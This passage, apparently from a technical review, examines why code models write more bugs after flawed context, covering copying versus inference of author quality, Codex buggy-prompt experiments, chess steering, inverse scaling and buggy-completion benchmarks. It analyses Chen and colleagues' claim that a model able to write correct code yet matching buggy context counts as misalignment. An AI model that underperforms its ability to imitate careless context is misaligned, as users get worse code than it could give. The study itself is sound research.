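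The predicted rate also cannot exceed 30%, the rate of the most careless authors, however many flawed functions the context contains. With one flawed and one correct option, quality inference alone therefore makes the flaw the likelier continuation only if some type of author makes that mistake more than half the time. Copying has no such limit, because in the cache model the flaw's probability approaches 1 as examples accumulate.

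Both routes are Bayesian. The cache formula follows from assuming that each file has its own next-token probabilities, which vary around the corpus average according to a Dirichlet distribution with concentration γ. With the cache formula, the model infers a habit after one particular prefix, whereas in the other route it infers a level of care that affects everything the author writes.

Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples in the prompt, the model's most likely answer matches the most likely answer under the concept behind the prompt. If that concept is a careless author, the most likely continuation includes the author's mistakes. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly, that a simple statistical process generated the documents, and that the prompt's concept differs enough from the alternatives. Real code meets none of these conditions exactly.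 Xie and colleagues supported the theory with small networks trained on artificial data. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models in practical use.

### Evidence from chess

Chess offers a cleaner test than code because every player has a rating. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) infers skill from moves using a separate n-gram model for each skill level. It assigns each game to the level whose model gives the moves the lowest total surprisal, which is the most probable level under Bayes' rule if all levels are equally common.

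A single model can learn to do something similar without any ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small transformers solely to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games. A simple classifier trained on the larger network's internal activity distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same method reached 69.3% on an untrained network.

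Karvonen then had the model play against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. From the normal starting position it scored 69.6%, counting a draw as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, it scored 16.7%. The random moves could have put the model in positions it could not handle, or they could have looked like weak play, which the model then continued.

To find out, Karvonen computed the average difference in the network's activity between games by strong and weak players, and added this difference while the model played. After random openings, this raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%, about halfway back to normal. From the normal starting position, it raised the score by less than three percentage points. Much of the lost skill was therefore still available, which supports quality inference. The remaining loss may reflect positions that were harder or less familiar,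 or an adjustment that was too crude.

The classifier also labeled 99.4% of the random openings as low-skill, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because it had only two labels to choose from and its training games contained nothing like 20 random moves. The networks were very small by current standards, with at most 50 million parameters. Still, the experiment shows that next-token training alone can produce a model that plays below its ability after bad moves.

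### When flawed context is informative

Learning to infer code quality helps a model predict its training data only if flaws cluster there, so that one flaw makes another more likely. There is good evidence that they cluster by author. In *Personalized Defect Prediction*, Jiang, Tan and Kim (2013) examined the work of four prolific Linux developers between 2005 and 2010. Among changes that involved `for` loops, 48.0% of one developer's were buggy, compared with 13.3% of another's. If these two developers replace the invented author types and are equally common, seeing three buggy changes by one author raises the expected bug rate for that author's next change from 31% to 47%, while seeing three clean ones lowers it to 19%.

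Jiang and colleagues compared four kernel developers. One had a lower rate of mistakes than the others on every construct in the comparison, which is consistent with being more careful in general. Another made more mistakes than a colleague with the modulo operator but fewer with everything else, which fits specific habits. A model could benefit from learning both a developer's general level of care and their specific habits. The developers may also have worked on parts of the kernel that differ in difficulty, so the rates may not reflect care alone.

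Other studies also link bugs to authorship. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) found that new authors with few commits were more likely to propose faulty patches. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work that found one-statement bugs were more frequent in code modified by the same developer, often when that developer had written a large block at once.

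The evidence for clustering by file is less clear. *Initial and Eventual Software Quality Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub* (2016) studied 87 GitHub projects and found that bugs were extremely concentrated. In one project, ipython, 5% of the files contained about half of the bugs. But some concentration is inevitable when bugs are scarce. If 100 bugs fell at random on 1,000 files, at least 90% of the files would have none. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) found that only 16–17% of the modules in 16 projects had any known fault, and that most of these had just one. Only five modules in the whole collection stood out as hotspots. The method undercounts faults, but on these figures one known bug is a weak sign that the same file contains another.

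Clustering is useful to a model only if the context indicates which cluster the code belongs to. A flaw can indicate this even if the model doesn't identify it as a flaw, as long as it is more common among careless authors. Confusing names or missing tests can also indicate it. Some bugs reveal very little about the cluster. In the shop discount example, a careful programmer implementing a different discount rule would also write `total > 100`, so the bug is no evidence of carelessness, although a model can still copy it. The old bugs that Ray and colleagues found to be as predictable as ordinary code may often be of this kind.

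The task must also leave room for error. If the instructions state the discount rule exactly, careless and careful authors will both usually get it right. Suppose clear instructions lower the flaw rate from 30% to 6% for careless authors and from 5% to 1% for careful ones. Quality inference can then change the flaw rate by at most five percentage points. Copying should weaken too, because the instructions make the correct token more probable. Large effects are therefore most likely when the request omits the relevant requirement, for example when a user asks for a database query without mentioning security.

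### What temperature does to the gap

The probabilities calculated so far match the frequency of flaws only when the model samples at temperature 1. Code tools often use lower temperatures, and a temperature of 0.2 raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the fifth power.

Suppose that the model chooses between one flawed and one correct option. After three flawed functions, the flaw has a probability of 0.295, and at temperature 0.2 this becomes 0.295⁵/(0.295⁵ + 0.705⁵), or about 1.3%. The context gap, which was 22 percentage points at temperature 1, almost disappears. The copied token from the cache example goes the other way:

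| Source of the flaw | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality inference, three clean functions | 7.3% | under 0.001% |
| Quality inference, three flawed functions | 29.5% | 1.3% |
| Pattern copying, one earlier occurrence | 53% | 62% |
| Pattern copying, three earlier occurrences | 76% | 99.7% |

A large context gap at low temperature therefore requires tasks in which the flaw is already the more likely option. An average flaw rate of 29.5% can hide such tasks. For example, the flaw could have a probability of 90% in a quarter of the tasks and about 9% in the rest. Temperature 0.2 would then produce the flaw almost every time in that quarter and almost never elsewhere, for an overall rate of 25%. The flaw can also be the most likely option because several correct alternatives divide the remaining probability. Against three correct tokens at 23.5% each, a flawed token at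 29.5% rises to 51% at temperature 0.2.

In ordinary use, lowering the temperature seems to help. *DeepGuard* (2026), which presents a method for training models to write secure code, reports that lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised the rate of outputs that were both correct and secure by 11.77% for one 8-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes this to insecure code often being among the less probable continuations.

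*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) explains this benefit as a majority vote. A model that fits its training data perfectly reproduces the average of its authors, so at temperature 1 it cannot outperform the best of them. At low temperature it picks the option with the most support, so mistakes that only a few authors make are outvoted. The paper tested this with chess models, one trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature near zero, both played at about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which the paper links to less variety in its training games.

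Choosing the likeliest continuation works like a majority vote among the people who wrote the training data, and it fails when they share a mistake. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but did little better than a single expert at temperature 1. Greedy decoding worked because the experts' false beliefs were independent. Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so the majority can be wrong.

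Zhang and colleagues' theorem about averaging assumes that every author is equally likely to have written any given input. That assumption no longer holds when a model infers quality from context, because flawed context gives careless authors more weight in the average. Correct code is still the likeliest continuation if each of them makes different mistakes. But if most of them share a habit, such as pasting user input straight into a database query, the flaw becomes the likeliest continuation, and low temperature makes it nearly certain.

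### Two other explanations

A context gap does not prove that either mechanism is at work, because flawed code may simply be harder to work with. It can be tangled or unlike most of the training data, and a model may then make more errors, as it would on any unusual input. In that case the model has lost some of its ability, whereas in quality inference it could still write the better code but gives it less probability. The chess experiment suggests that both effects can contribute. In the experiment by Halawi and colleagues, the better answers at layer 16 show that wrong examples had not simply destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

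The model may also be following a convention. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014) found that a third of code reviews contain feedback about conventions. Programmers evidently care about consistency, so developers of coding assistants have reason to train for it. If every function in a file returns −1 on failure, a new function that raises an exception may break the code that calls it, even if exceptions are generally better practice. A model trained to match existing code may reproduce a flaw that it would correct if asked to review the file. In that case, the copying comes from a preference acquired in post-training and may be what the user wants.

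All four explanations predict more flaws when the new code could repeat the flaw in the context. Their predictions differ when that flaw is unrelated to the task, as when a file contains unsafe database queries and the task is to write a function that sorts dates.

| Explanation | Prediction when the flaws are unrelated to the task |
|---|---|
| Pattern copying | Little or no change, because the flawed construct has no place in the new code |
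| Quality inference | More flaws of many kinds, up to the rate typical of careless authors |
| Lost ability | More failures of many kinds, and just as many after code that is correct but equally unusual or hard to read |
| Convention-following | Little or no change, unless the flaws suggest a general rule, such as never checking inputs |

Experimenters can test whether a model is inferring the quality of the surrounding code or just copying its patterns by planting one class of vulnerability in a repository and checking new code for others. The planted class has to be quite different from the ones they check for. For example, unsafe database queries and unsafe system commands both come from joining user input to a string, so a model could produce one by approximately copying the other, and the result would look like quality inference.

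If unrelated flaws increase errors, a control with correct but confusing code helps show whether the cause is quality inference or lost ability. Changing the instructions is a less decisive test. Asking the model to put correctness before consistency should reduce convention-following, but it could also weaken quality inference, because careless authors rarely work under such requests.

An experiment that samples at low temperature can also miss a real effect. In the worked example, flawed context raised the flaw rate from 7.3% to 29.5%, but at temperature 0.2 the model would produce the flaw only about once in 80 attempts even with that context, so a few dozen samples could easily contain none. Sampling at temperature 1, or reading the probabilities directly, would test quality inference more fairly.

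## Flawed examples in the prompt, and the effect of model size

To test their prediction about confused code, Chen and colleagues gave Codex the same programming tasks after correct examples and after buggy ones. They used 158 of the HumanEval problems. For the first 30, alphabetically by function name, they wrote an extra solution with a subtle bug.

Each prompt ended with the description of a task for the model to solve. Before it, the researchers placed three example problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or nothing. They drew the examples at random from the 30 problems, excluding the current task. In some prompts they also put a comment just before the task, telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". They sampled the model's solutions at a temperature of 0.2 and ran the usual unit tests on them.

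The bugs were of kinds common in public code, such as loops that run once too often and single-character typos. The faulty code compiled and often ran without an error message, but gave a wrong answer. One problem, for example, asks for a function that sorts the letters within each word of a sentence. The buggy solution split the sentence into words but then sorted the letters of the whole sentence for each word, because it used `s` (the sentence) where it needed `i` (the word). It gave the right answer for "hello" and the wrong one for "Hello World!!!". The problem description listed both cases with their correct answers, so the prompt contained enough information to expose the bug.

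Codex wrote correct programs less often after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling the model to write correct code helped a little. Chen and colleagues plot these results as curves but give no numbers, so the exact size of the gap is hard to determine. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so some of the gap may come from correct examples helping rather than buggy ones doing harm.

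The examples solved different problems from the task, so a bug in them often had no obvious place in the new program. Exact copying is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, and quality inference fits better. But some bugs, such as a loop that runs once too often, can occur in almost any program, and pass rates don't show which errors made a program fail.

Chen and colleagues used a low temperature and nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. These settings suppress unlikely flaws, so on some tasks the buggy examples must have made a wrong choice about as likely as the right one, or more likely.

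### Whether the result is misalignment

Chen and colleagues call this result misalignment. They distinguish it from incompetence, in which a model fails because it lacks the ability. Suppose a model produces output B when the user would prefer output A. On their definition, the model is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

- It is capable of producing A.
- It is capable of telling situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

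Here, a model counts as capable of a behavior even if the behavior would appear only with a better prompt, a small amount of further training or a direct change to the network.

The same model made fewer errors after correct examples, which is measured evidence for the first condition. For the second, the researchers assumed that they could easily train the model to detect an instruction to write correct code, like the one they had given it. This is probably true, but it doesn't establish much, because a model could learn to recognize the instruction and still be unable to tell which of its possible programs is correct.

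The definition is also broad, because almost any failure that a better prompt would prevent meets the first condition. Chen and colleagues present it as provisional and acknowledge that it has problems.

Chen and colleagues also consider a more serious objection, that buggy examples may be too unfamiliar for the model to write good code after seeing them. The result would then be the lost ability described in the previous section. They think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose common bugs.

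This reply has some support. Changing one character leaves nearly all of the text as it was, and Ray and colleagues found that long-lived bugs are about as predictable as ordinary code. However, the whole prompt has to be familiar, not just each bug. The buggy prompts contained three short exercises, each with a careful description, and at least some of the solutions failed the examples in their own descriptions. Public code has many bugs but probably few files like that. Measuring the surprisal of the prompts, or adding a control with correct but unusual solutions, would have tested the objection more directly than arguing about what GitHub contains.

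A gap that grows with model size does not necessarily mean that larger models are more sensitive to flawed code. The effect of size may therefore not be further evidence against the objection, even if larger models cope better with unfamiliar input.

### What a growing gap means

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that larger Codex models wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. But correctness relative to the same model's results on prompts without bugs got worse with size.

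That can happen even if flawed context affects every model equally. Suppose that buggy examples halve the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. Halving them gives 1 to 18, or one success in 19 attempts, which is 5.3%. A model that succeeds half the time has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 2, or 33.3%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

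| Correct after clean examples | Correct after buggy examples | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 |

In general, a success rate of p falls to p/(2 − p), a drop of p(1 − p)/(2 − p). The drop is largest, at about 17 percentage points, for a model that succeeds 59% of the time. It is small for weak models, which rarely succeed anyway, and for strong ones, which succeed by a large margin.

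Codex's solve rates were in the range where the gap widens. With no examples, the 300-million-parameter model solved 13.2% of HumanEval and the 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8%. Halving the odds of success for both would lower these rates to 7.1% and 16.8%, a gap of about 6 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger. The growing gap is therefore what one would expect if sensitivity did not change with size. Larger Codex models may also have been more sensitive, but showing that would require comparing odds ratios.

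For a programmer who has to work in a flawed code base, the most important thing is how often a model writes correct code, and the larger Codex model did so more often. The gap between its results with clean and flawed context measures how many more programs it could have got right with cleaner context.

The table also shows why a small gap on an easy test would not mean that newer models are immune to buggy examples. The best models of late 2025 scored above 95% on HumanEval. If buggy examples still halved the odds of success, a model at 95% would lose only 4.5 percentage points. A fair comparison with Codex would need tasks that the newer models solve about as often as Codex solved these.

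### Imitation and inverse scaling

Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist, and perhaps get worse, as models grew. McKenzie and colleagues studied the more general trend of inverse scaling, in which a model's performance on a task gets worse as it gets better at predicting text. They ran a public contest to find examples, received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. The models in the study covered a 100,000-fold range of training computation.

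McKenzie and colleagues class the Codex result as unwanted imitation. Their reasoning is close to quality inference, but they add that the inference improves with model size. Larger models are better at predicting patterns in general, so they should also be better at predicting bad ones.

The contest gave limited support to this explanation. Only one of the 11 winning tasks fell into the category, and it tested logic. The model read, for example, that if John has a pet then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. It had to judge whether it follows that John has no pet. It does, but people often get such questions wrong. Small models were right almost every time and large ones almost never, which could mean the large ones had learned the human error. But the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a general shift toward answering "No" would have produced the same results.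 GPT-4, a later model, was almost always right.

Other trends also reversed when researchers tested Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters. Performance on seven of the 11 tasks began to improve again at the largest sizes. McKenzie and colleagues consider unwanted imitation hard to forecast. Larger models might learn when to trust the prompt over their training data, or they might reproduce the training data more faithfully. The Codex trend comes from models of up to 12 billion parameters, so it is a poor basis for predicting the behavior of much larger ones.

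Another of the winning tasks may help explain why the instruction to write correct code had so little effect. The prompt asked for six symbols that alternate between A and B but end unexpectedly, and then gave the first five: A, B, A, B, A. The right answer was another A. All of the models did poorly. Among the larger ones, only GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3 further trained on highly rated answers ever gave the right answer, though the smallest model in nearly every series sometimes did. In most of these models, an instruction could not override a pattern in the same prompt. However, "unexpectedly" could mean several things.

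### When the context is right and habit is wrong

Flaws can also come from training, without any flawed code in the prompt. Chen and colleagues asked Codex models to write code that sets up encryption, using five prompts and about 30,000 samples. They counted code as clearly insecure if it used an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or the weak ECB mode of the AES cipher. Models of every size often produced such code, and there was no clear trend over a tenfold range of model sizes.

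In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested models on prompts that directly conflict with a habit from training. Python lets programmers reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `print` returns an object's length and `len` displays the object, so any later code has to use the swapped names.

The researchers took 1,000 functions from public Python repositories and added a line above each one to swap two of the built-in functions it used. They then compared the probability a model gave to the original code, which was now wrong because it ignored the swap, with the probability it gave to a corrected version that exchanged the two names.

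Every model always gave the wrong version a higher probability than the correct one. In OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT families, larger models favored the wrong version more strongly. Salesforce's CodeGen models changed little with size, but the versions with extra Python training favored it more strongly than the models they were built from. The larger of two Codex models favored it less strongly, but two models are too few to show a trend.

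Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed both versions to chat models and asked them to pick the correct one. Two of Anthropic's Claude models were right 10–18% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Next-token training can explain both this result and the Codex experiment, even though Codex was influenced too much by the code in its prompt and these models too little. It trains a model to continue with what usually comes next, which was wrong in both cases. Code with bugs is evidence that more bugs will follow, so three buggy examples make another bug more likely. Swapping two built-in functions is very rare, and in nearly all training code `len` measures length, so a single unusual line does little to change the prediction.

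The influence of a piece of context depends on how well similar context predicted the next tokens during training, so larger models do not simply rely more, or less, on context. This may be another reason why the instruction in the Codex experiment had so little effect. Few files on GitHub contain a comment asking for correct code despite earlier bugs, so the model had little chance to learn what kind of code follows such a comment.

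### Errors that follow a model's own errors

In the Codex experiment, people wrote the flawed examples. A coding agent also works from its own earlier output, so its mistakes can become the flawed context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), using a simple arithmetic task. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

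Almost all of the models did the first step nearly perfectly but became less accurate as the task went on. Either the longer input or the models' own earlier errors might have caused this. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They varied only the share of errors and kept the length of the conversation the same.

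The model was less accurate when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, so one wrong total did not automatically make the next answer wrong. However, this scoring could penalize a model that corrected an earlier mistake by returning to the true total.

Larger models could largely handle long input, but errors in that input still made them less accurate. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

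Copying does not easily explain these results, because each turn called for a new total and repeating an old wrong number would rarely help. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model is producing the most likely continuation of its context, and that a record full of errors makes it drift toward a personality that makes errors. This explanation is close to quality inference. Lost ability could also explain the results, since a history of wrong totals is unusual input for the model to continue.

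Small changes in accuracy matter a lot in long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing n steps without error is pⁿ. That chance falls below one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 35 steps at 98%. It falls faster if errors make further errors more likely.

Reasoning before answering made a large difference. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of what share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were.

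Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever is in the context. The context also no longer included the models' reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have approached each turn afresh. Their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, which fits the second reason.

When the researchers prompted ordinary models to reason step by step, accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. They also told models to recheck their previous total at every turn. This helped Google's Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text used up their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. It barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made mistakes in the recalculation.

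Removing old turns from the context worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when given only the most recent turns. This suits a running total, because the model needs only the last total. Removing context is harder with software, where the flawed file may also define functions that the new code has to call.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from adding numbers rather than programming. Each turn had one right answer, and the model never had to decide whether an existing construction was a mistake or a convention. Sinha and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in records of failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks, none of them mainly about programming. They estimated that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They based these estimates on descriptions of the failures and did not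 vary the errors in the context. They also note that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks.

The thinking-mode result is still a good reason not to assume that current models behave like Codex. It shows that a model can ignore errors in its context when the prompt contains everything it needs to work out the answer on its own. If a programming task leaves a requirement unstated, the model has less to reason from, so the surrounding code may still strongly influence its answer.

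### Why a lower loss does not remove the effect

Models have recently become much better at predicting code. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own code base kept out of training. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

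Models that predict code better probably write fewer bugs after buggy code in many cases, because they can make better use of a task description and of the code that the new function has to work with. But where flawed files do continue with more flaws, a model still lowers its loss by predicting those flaws.

Suppose that, in files whose earlier loops contain the `<=` slip, the next loop repeats the slip 60% of the time. A model that ignores the earlier loops gives the slip a probability of 10% and the correct operator 90%, so its loss (average surprisal) at these places is 0.6 × 3.32 + 0.4 × 0.15, or about 2.05 bits. A model that has learned the pattern gives the slip 60% and the correct operator 40%, so its loss is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or about 0.97 bits. The second model has less than half the loss of the first, but with greedy decoding it writes the slip every time, while the first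 always writes the correct operator.

This difference would barely change a company's overall loss figure. If one token in 1,000 came from such a place, the second model's advantage would lower the average loss by only about 0.001 bits per token. The effect of flawed context could therefore grow, shrink or stay the same while the loss curve falls.

The larger Codex models predicted code better and wrote more correct programs, but they also had a wider gap between correct and buggy prompts. Their loss on unseen Python code was proportional to N^−0.13, where N is the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters had a loss about 26% lower.

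Pretraining loss also does not reflect anything that happens to a model after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. The loss therefore does not capture either of the reasons Sinha and colleagues suggest for the success of thinking models: reinforcement learning and the removal of old reasoning from the context.

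## Completion benchmarks: unfinished or reused code that already contains a bug

The buggy examples that Chen and colleagues put in Codex's prompt were solutions to other problems. A completion tool can face a harder situation, in which the programmer has typed a few lines of a function, one of them is wrong, and the tool has to finish the function.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced this problem as buggy-code completion in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. They call the bugs "potential" because unfinished code cannot fail a test. A potential bug is a pattern in the prefix that can become a bug in the finished program, depending on the code that follows.

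### A bug halfway through a function

One example is the HumanEval task `below_zero`. The function receives a list of deposits and withdrawals and must return True if the account balance ever falls below zero. The usual solution starts with a balance of zero, adds each item with `balance += op`, and returns True if `balance < 0`.

Dinh and colleagues changed `+=` to `-=`. For deposits of 1 and 2, the balance should be 1 and then 3, so the function should return False. With `-=`, the balance is −1 after the first deposit. If the model then adds the usual check, `if balance < 0`, the function returns True.

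A correct continuation still exists. The variable now always holds the negative of the real balance, so `if balance > 0` gives the right answer for every list. But checking for a positive number is strange in a function called `below_zero`. A programmer who noticed the problem would correct the operator instead, but a tool that can only add code after the cursor can't do that.

The researchers built two datasets. Buggy-HumanEval has 1,896 cases, each made by flipping an operator in a correct HumanEval solution. They kept a case only if the altered code failed the tests when completed with the rest of the original solution. Buggy-FixEval contains human mistakes. It draws on rejected and accepted submissions to programming problems and takes its unfinished code from the rejected ones. They tested models from the CodeGen and InCoder families.

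| Dataset | Pass@1 after a clean prefix | Pass@1 after a buggy prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy-HumanEval | 41.1–54.9% | 0.5–3.1% |
| Buggy-FixEval | 24.1–37.8% | 1.2–4.3% |

Every model therefore lost at least 38 percentage points on the first dataset and almost 20 on the second.

### Why the scores fall so far

These gaps are very large, but they are weak evidence that the models matched the quality of the code they were given. A model's score could fall this way even if the code it wrote was no worse. For example, a model might ignore the flipped operator and write exactly what it would have written after the clean prefix. On buggy-HumanEval, it might score 50% with clean prefixes but would score close to zero with buggy ones, because the benchmark excludes cases in which the normal completion still works.

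Dinh and colleagues describe two failure modes. In one, the model continued as if the code were correct. In the other, it changed its continuation in response to the bug but failed to work around it.

Next-token training does little to make a model respond to a bug in the code it is completing. A programmer who types `-=` by accident usually doesn't notice and goes on to write `if balance < 0`, so that line is the best prediction of what comes next, however careful the programmer generally is. Models failed in a similar way in the experiment with swapped built-in functions, where they also wrote the usual code after a line that should have changed everything below it.

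CodeGen-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, solved 3.1% of the buggy-HumanEval cases with the buggy prefix and 9.3% with only the task description. This gap is not necessarily stronger evidence of harm, because the prefix made the task harder, which is enough to explain a lower score. Although the prefix was part of a correct solution apart from the flipped operator, the model had to follow `-=` with an unusual check instead of writing `+=` and the usual check, as it could when starting from nothing.

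Quality inference would cause extra mistakes unrelated to the flipped operator, but pass rates do not separate these from other mistakes. The cases that Dinh and colleagues discarded would have been a better test. In those cases the normal completion still passes after the flip, so a lower score would mean that the odd-looking code had made the model write worse code.

### Finding the bug and repairing it

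The models' own probabilities often indicated where the bug was. When Dinh and colleagues picked the line to which a model gave the lowest probability, it was the buggy line in about 82% of the buggy-HumanEval cases and 53% of the buggy-FixEval cases. So a model could give `-=` an unusually low probability and still continue the code as though it were correct. A model computes these probabilities as it predicts each token, but ordinary generation doesn't use a token's probability once the token is part of the context.

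The lower figure for buggy-FixEval fits the earlier finding that many real bugs look ordinary. Code that a programmer wrongly thought was correct may look consistent with the code around it, unlike a randomly flipped operator, which often clashes. Both figures are far higher than the 10% of Defects4J bugs for which InCoder ranked the faulty line first, but they come from short exercises with few lines to choose from.

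Dinh and colleagues tried three repairs:

- Delete the unfinished code and write the whole function from the task description. This is the method that scored 9.3% with CodeGen-2B.
- Complete the function first, then have a program-repair model fix the result.
- Find the suspicious line from its low probability, rewrite it, and then complete the function.

With all three methods, scores remained far below those for clean prefixes. Deleting the code is safe but throws away everything the programmer got right. Rewriting the code before completing it depends on finding the buggy line, which failed in nearly half of the buggy-FixEval cases, and a wrong guess may damage a correct line.

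*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) improves on earlier searches for faulty lines by training small classifiers, called probes, on signals from the model that wrote the code. The probes ranked the lines of programs already known to be wrong. At least one faulty line was among the top three in 81% of the programs by Qwen3-Coder and 71% of those by GPT-OSS-20B. This is an easier test than naming one line, and in practice a tool would first have to identify which programs are wrong. Still, the result suggests that newer models also carry usable information about mistakes they have just made.

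Another approach is to let the tool edit the existing code. In standard fill-in-the-middle completion, the model can write only the missing part. *From Completion to Editing* (2026) instead trains models to write a search-and-replace block, which specifies a piece of existing code and its replacement. In the paper's example, a function has a wrong loop variable above the gap, and the model fills the gap and corrects the variable in the same edit. With this format, a model could fix the `below_zero` bug by restoring `+=`. The poor scores on buggy-HumanEval are partly a result of not letting the model change existing code, a restriction that programmers don't face and newer tools can remove.

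### Copying from a neighboring function

Flawed code elsewhere in the file is a better test of copying, because the model can still give a correct, ordinary answer. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) put an irrelevant function above each HumanEval task. The function combined the description of another, randomly chosen task with a useless line of code, such as `pass` or `print("Hello world!")`. Jones and Steinhardt tested a version of Codex and a CodeGen model with 6.2 billion parameters, both with greedy decoding.

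Adding the extra function cut the share of tasks Codex solved from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%. It also raised the average share of Codex's answers containing the useless line from 4.5% to 81%. Decoding was greedy, so one earlier occurrence must often have been enough to make the flaw more likely than the correct code, as in the worked example of the cache model.

The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives a rough check on whether copying explains the whole loss. It shows the share of Codex's other answers that must have been correct if every answer containing the useless line was wrong.

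| Line in the irrelevant function | Answers with the line | Correct answers | Correct among the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 91.7% | 2.4% | 29% |
| `pass` | 92.7% | 3.0% | 41% |
| `assert False` | 92.7% | 3.3% | 45% |
| `return False` | 65.6% | 4.9% | 14% |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 62.2% | 10.6% | 28% |

For four of the five lines, Codex was about as accurate as usual, or better, when it did not copy the line. We would expect this from pattern copying, whereas if the useless function had made Codex write worse code in general, these answers should have been worse too. The check is crude because few answers avoided the line in the first three rows, and those may have been for easier tasks. For CodeGen, the same calculation gives between 7% and 26%, compared with its normal score of 25.6%, so something besides copying the line probably also lowered its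 accuracy.

Some of the copying may have been sensible prediction. Programmers write `pass` or `raise NotImplementedError` in functions they plan to fill in later, and a file with one empty function often has more. That does not explain `print("Hello world!")`, which Codex copied in 62% of its answers, or `return False`, which it sometimes wrote in functions that were supposed to return another type.

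In a second experiment, Jones and Steinhardt built the earlier function from the task itself. They copied the task's function header and the first few lines of its correct solution, then added wrong lines. Below this they placed the real task with the same correct first lines, and had the model continue. They called the wrong function an anchor, after people's tendency to keep their estimates too close to a number they have just heard.

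One type of anchor ended with a loop that printed each of the function's inputs. When the prompt included at least one line of the correct solution, Codex reproduced the loop's header in 32–61% of its answers and the print statement in 26–44%. Another type joined the inputs into a string called `tmp` and returned it. Codex wrote `return tmp` in 26–46% of its answers but copied the whole anchor function verbatim in only 7–12%. Changing the anchor function's name made almost no difference.

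Codex often combined parts of the anchor with parts of a correct solution. When asked for the elements two lists have in common, for example, it copied the anchor's loop over the inputs and put a membership check from a correct solution inside it. In 3–11% of answers, the borrowed loop was part of a correct program. Codex was still copying patterns, but in pieces rather than whole functions. The experiment's design strongly encourages copying because the prompt repeats the opening lines that the wrong lines followed the first time, and induction heads are suited to this kind of repetition.

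### Defective code in comments

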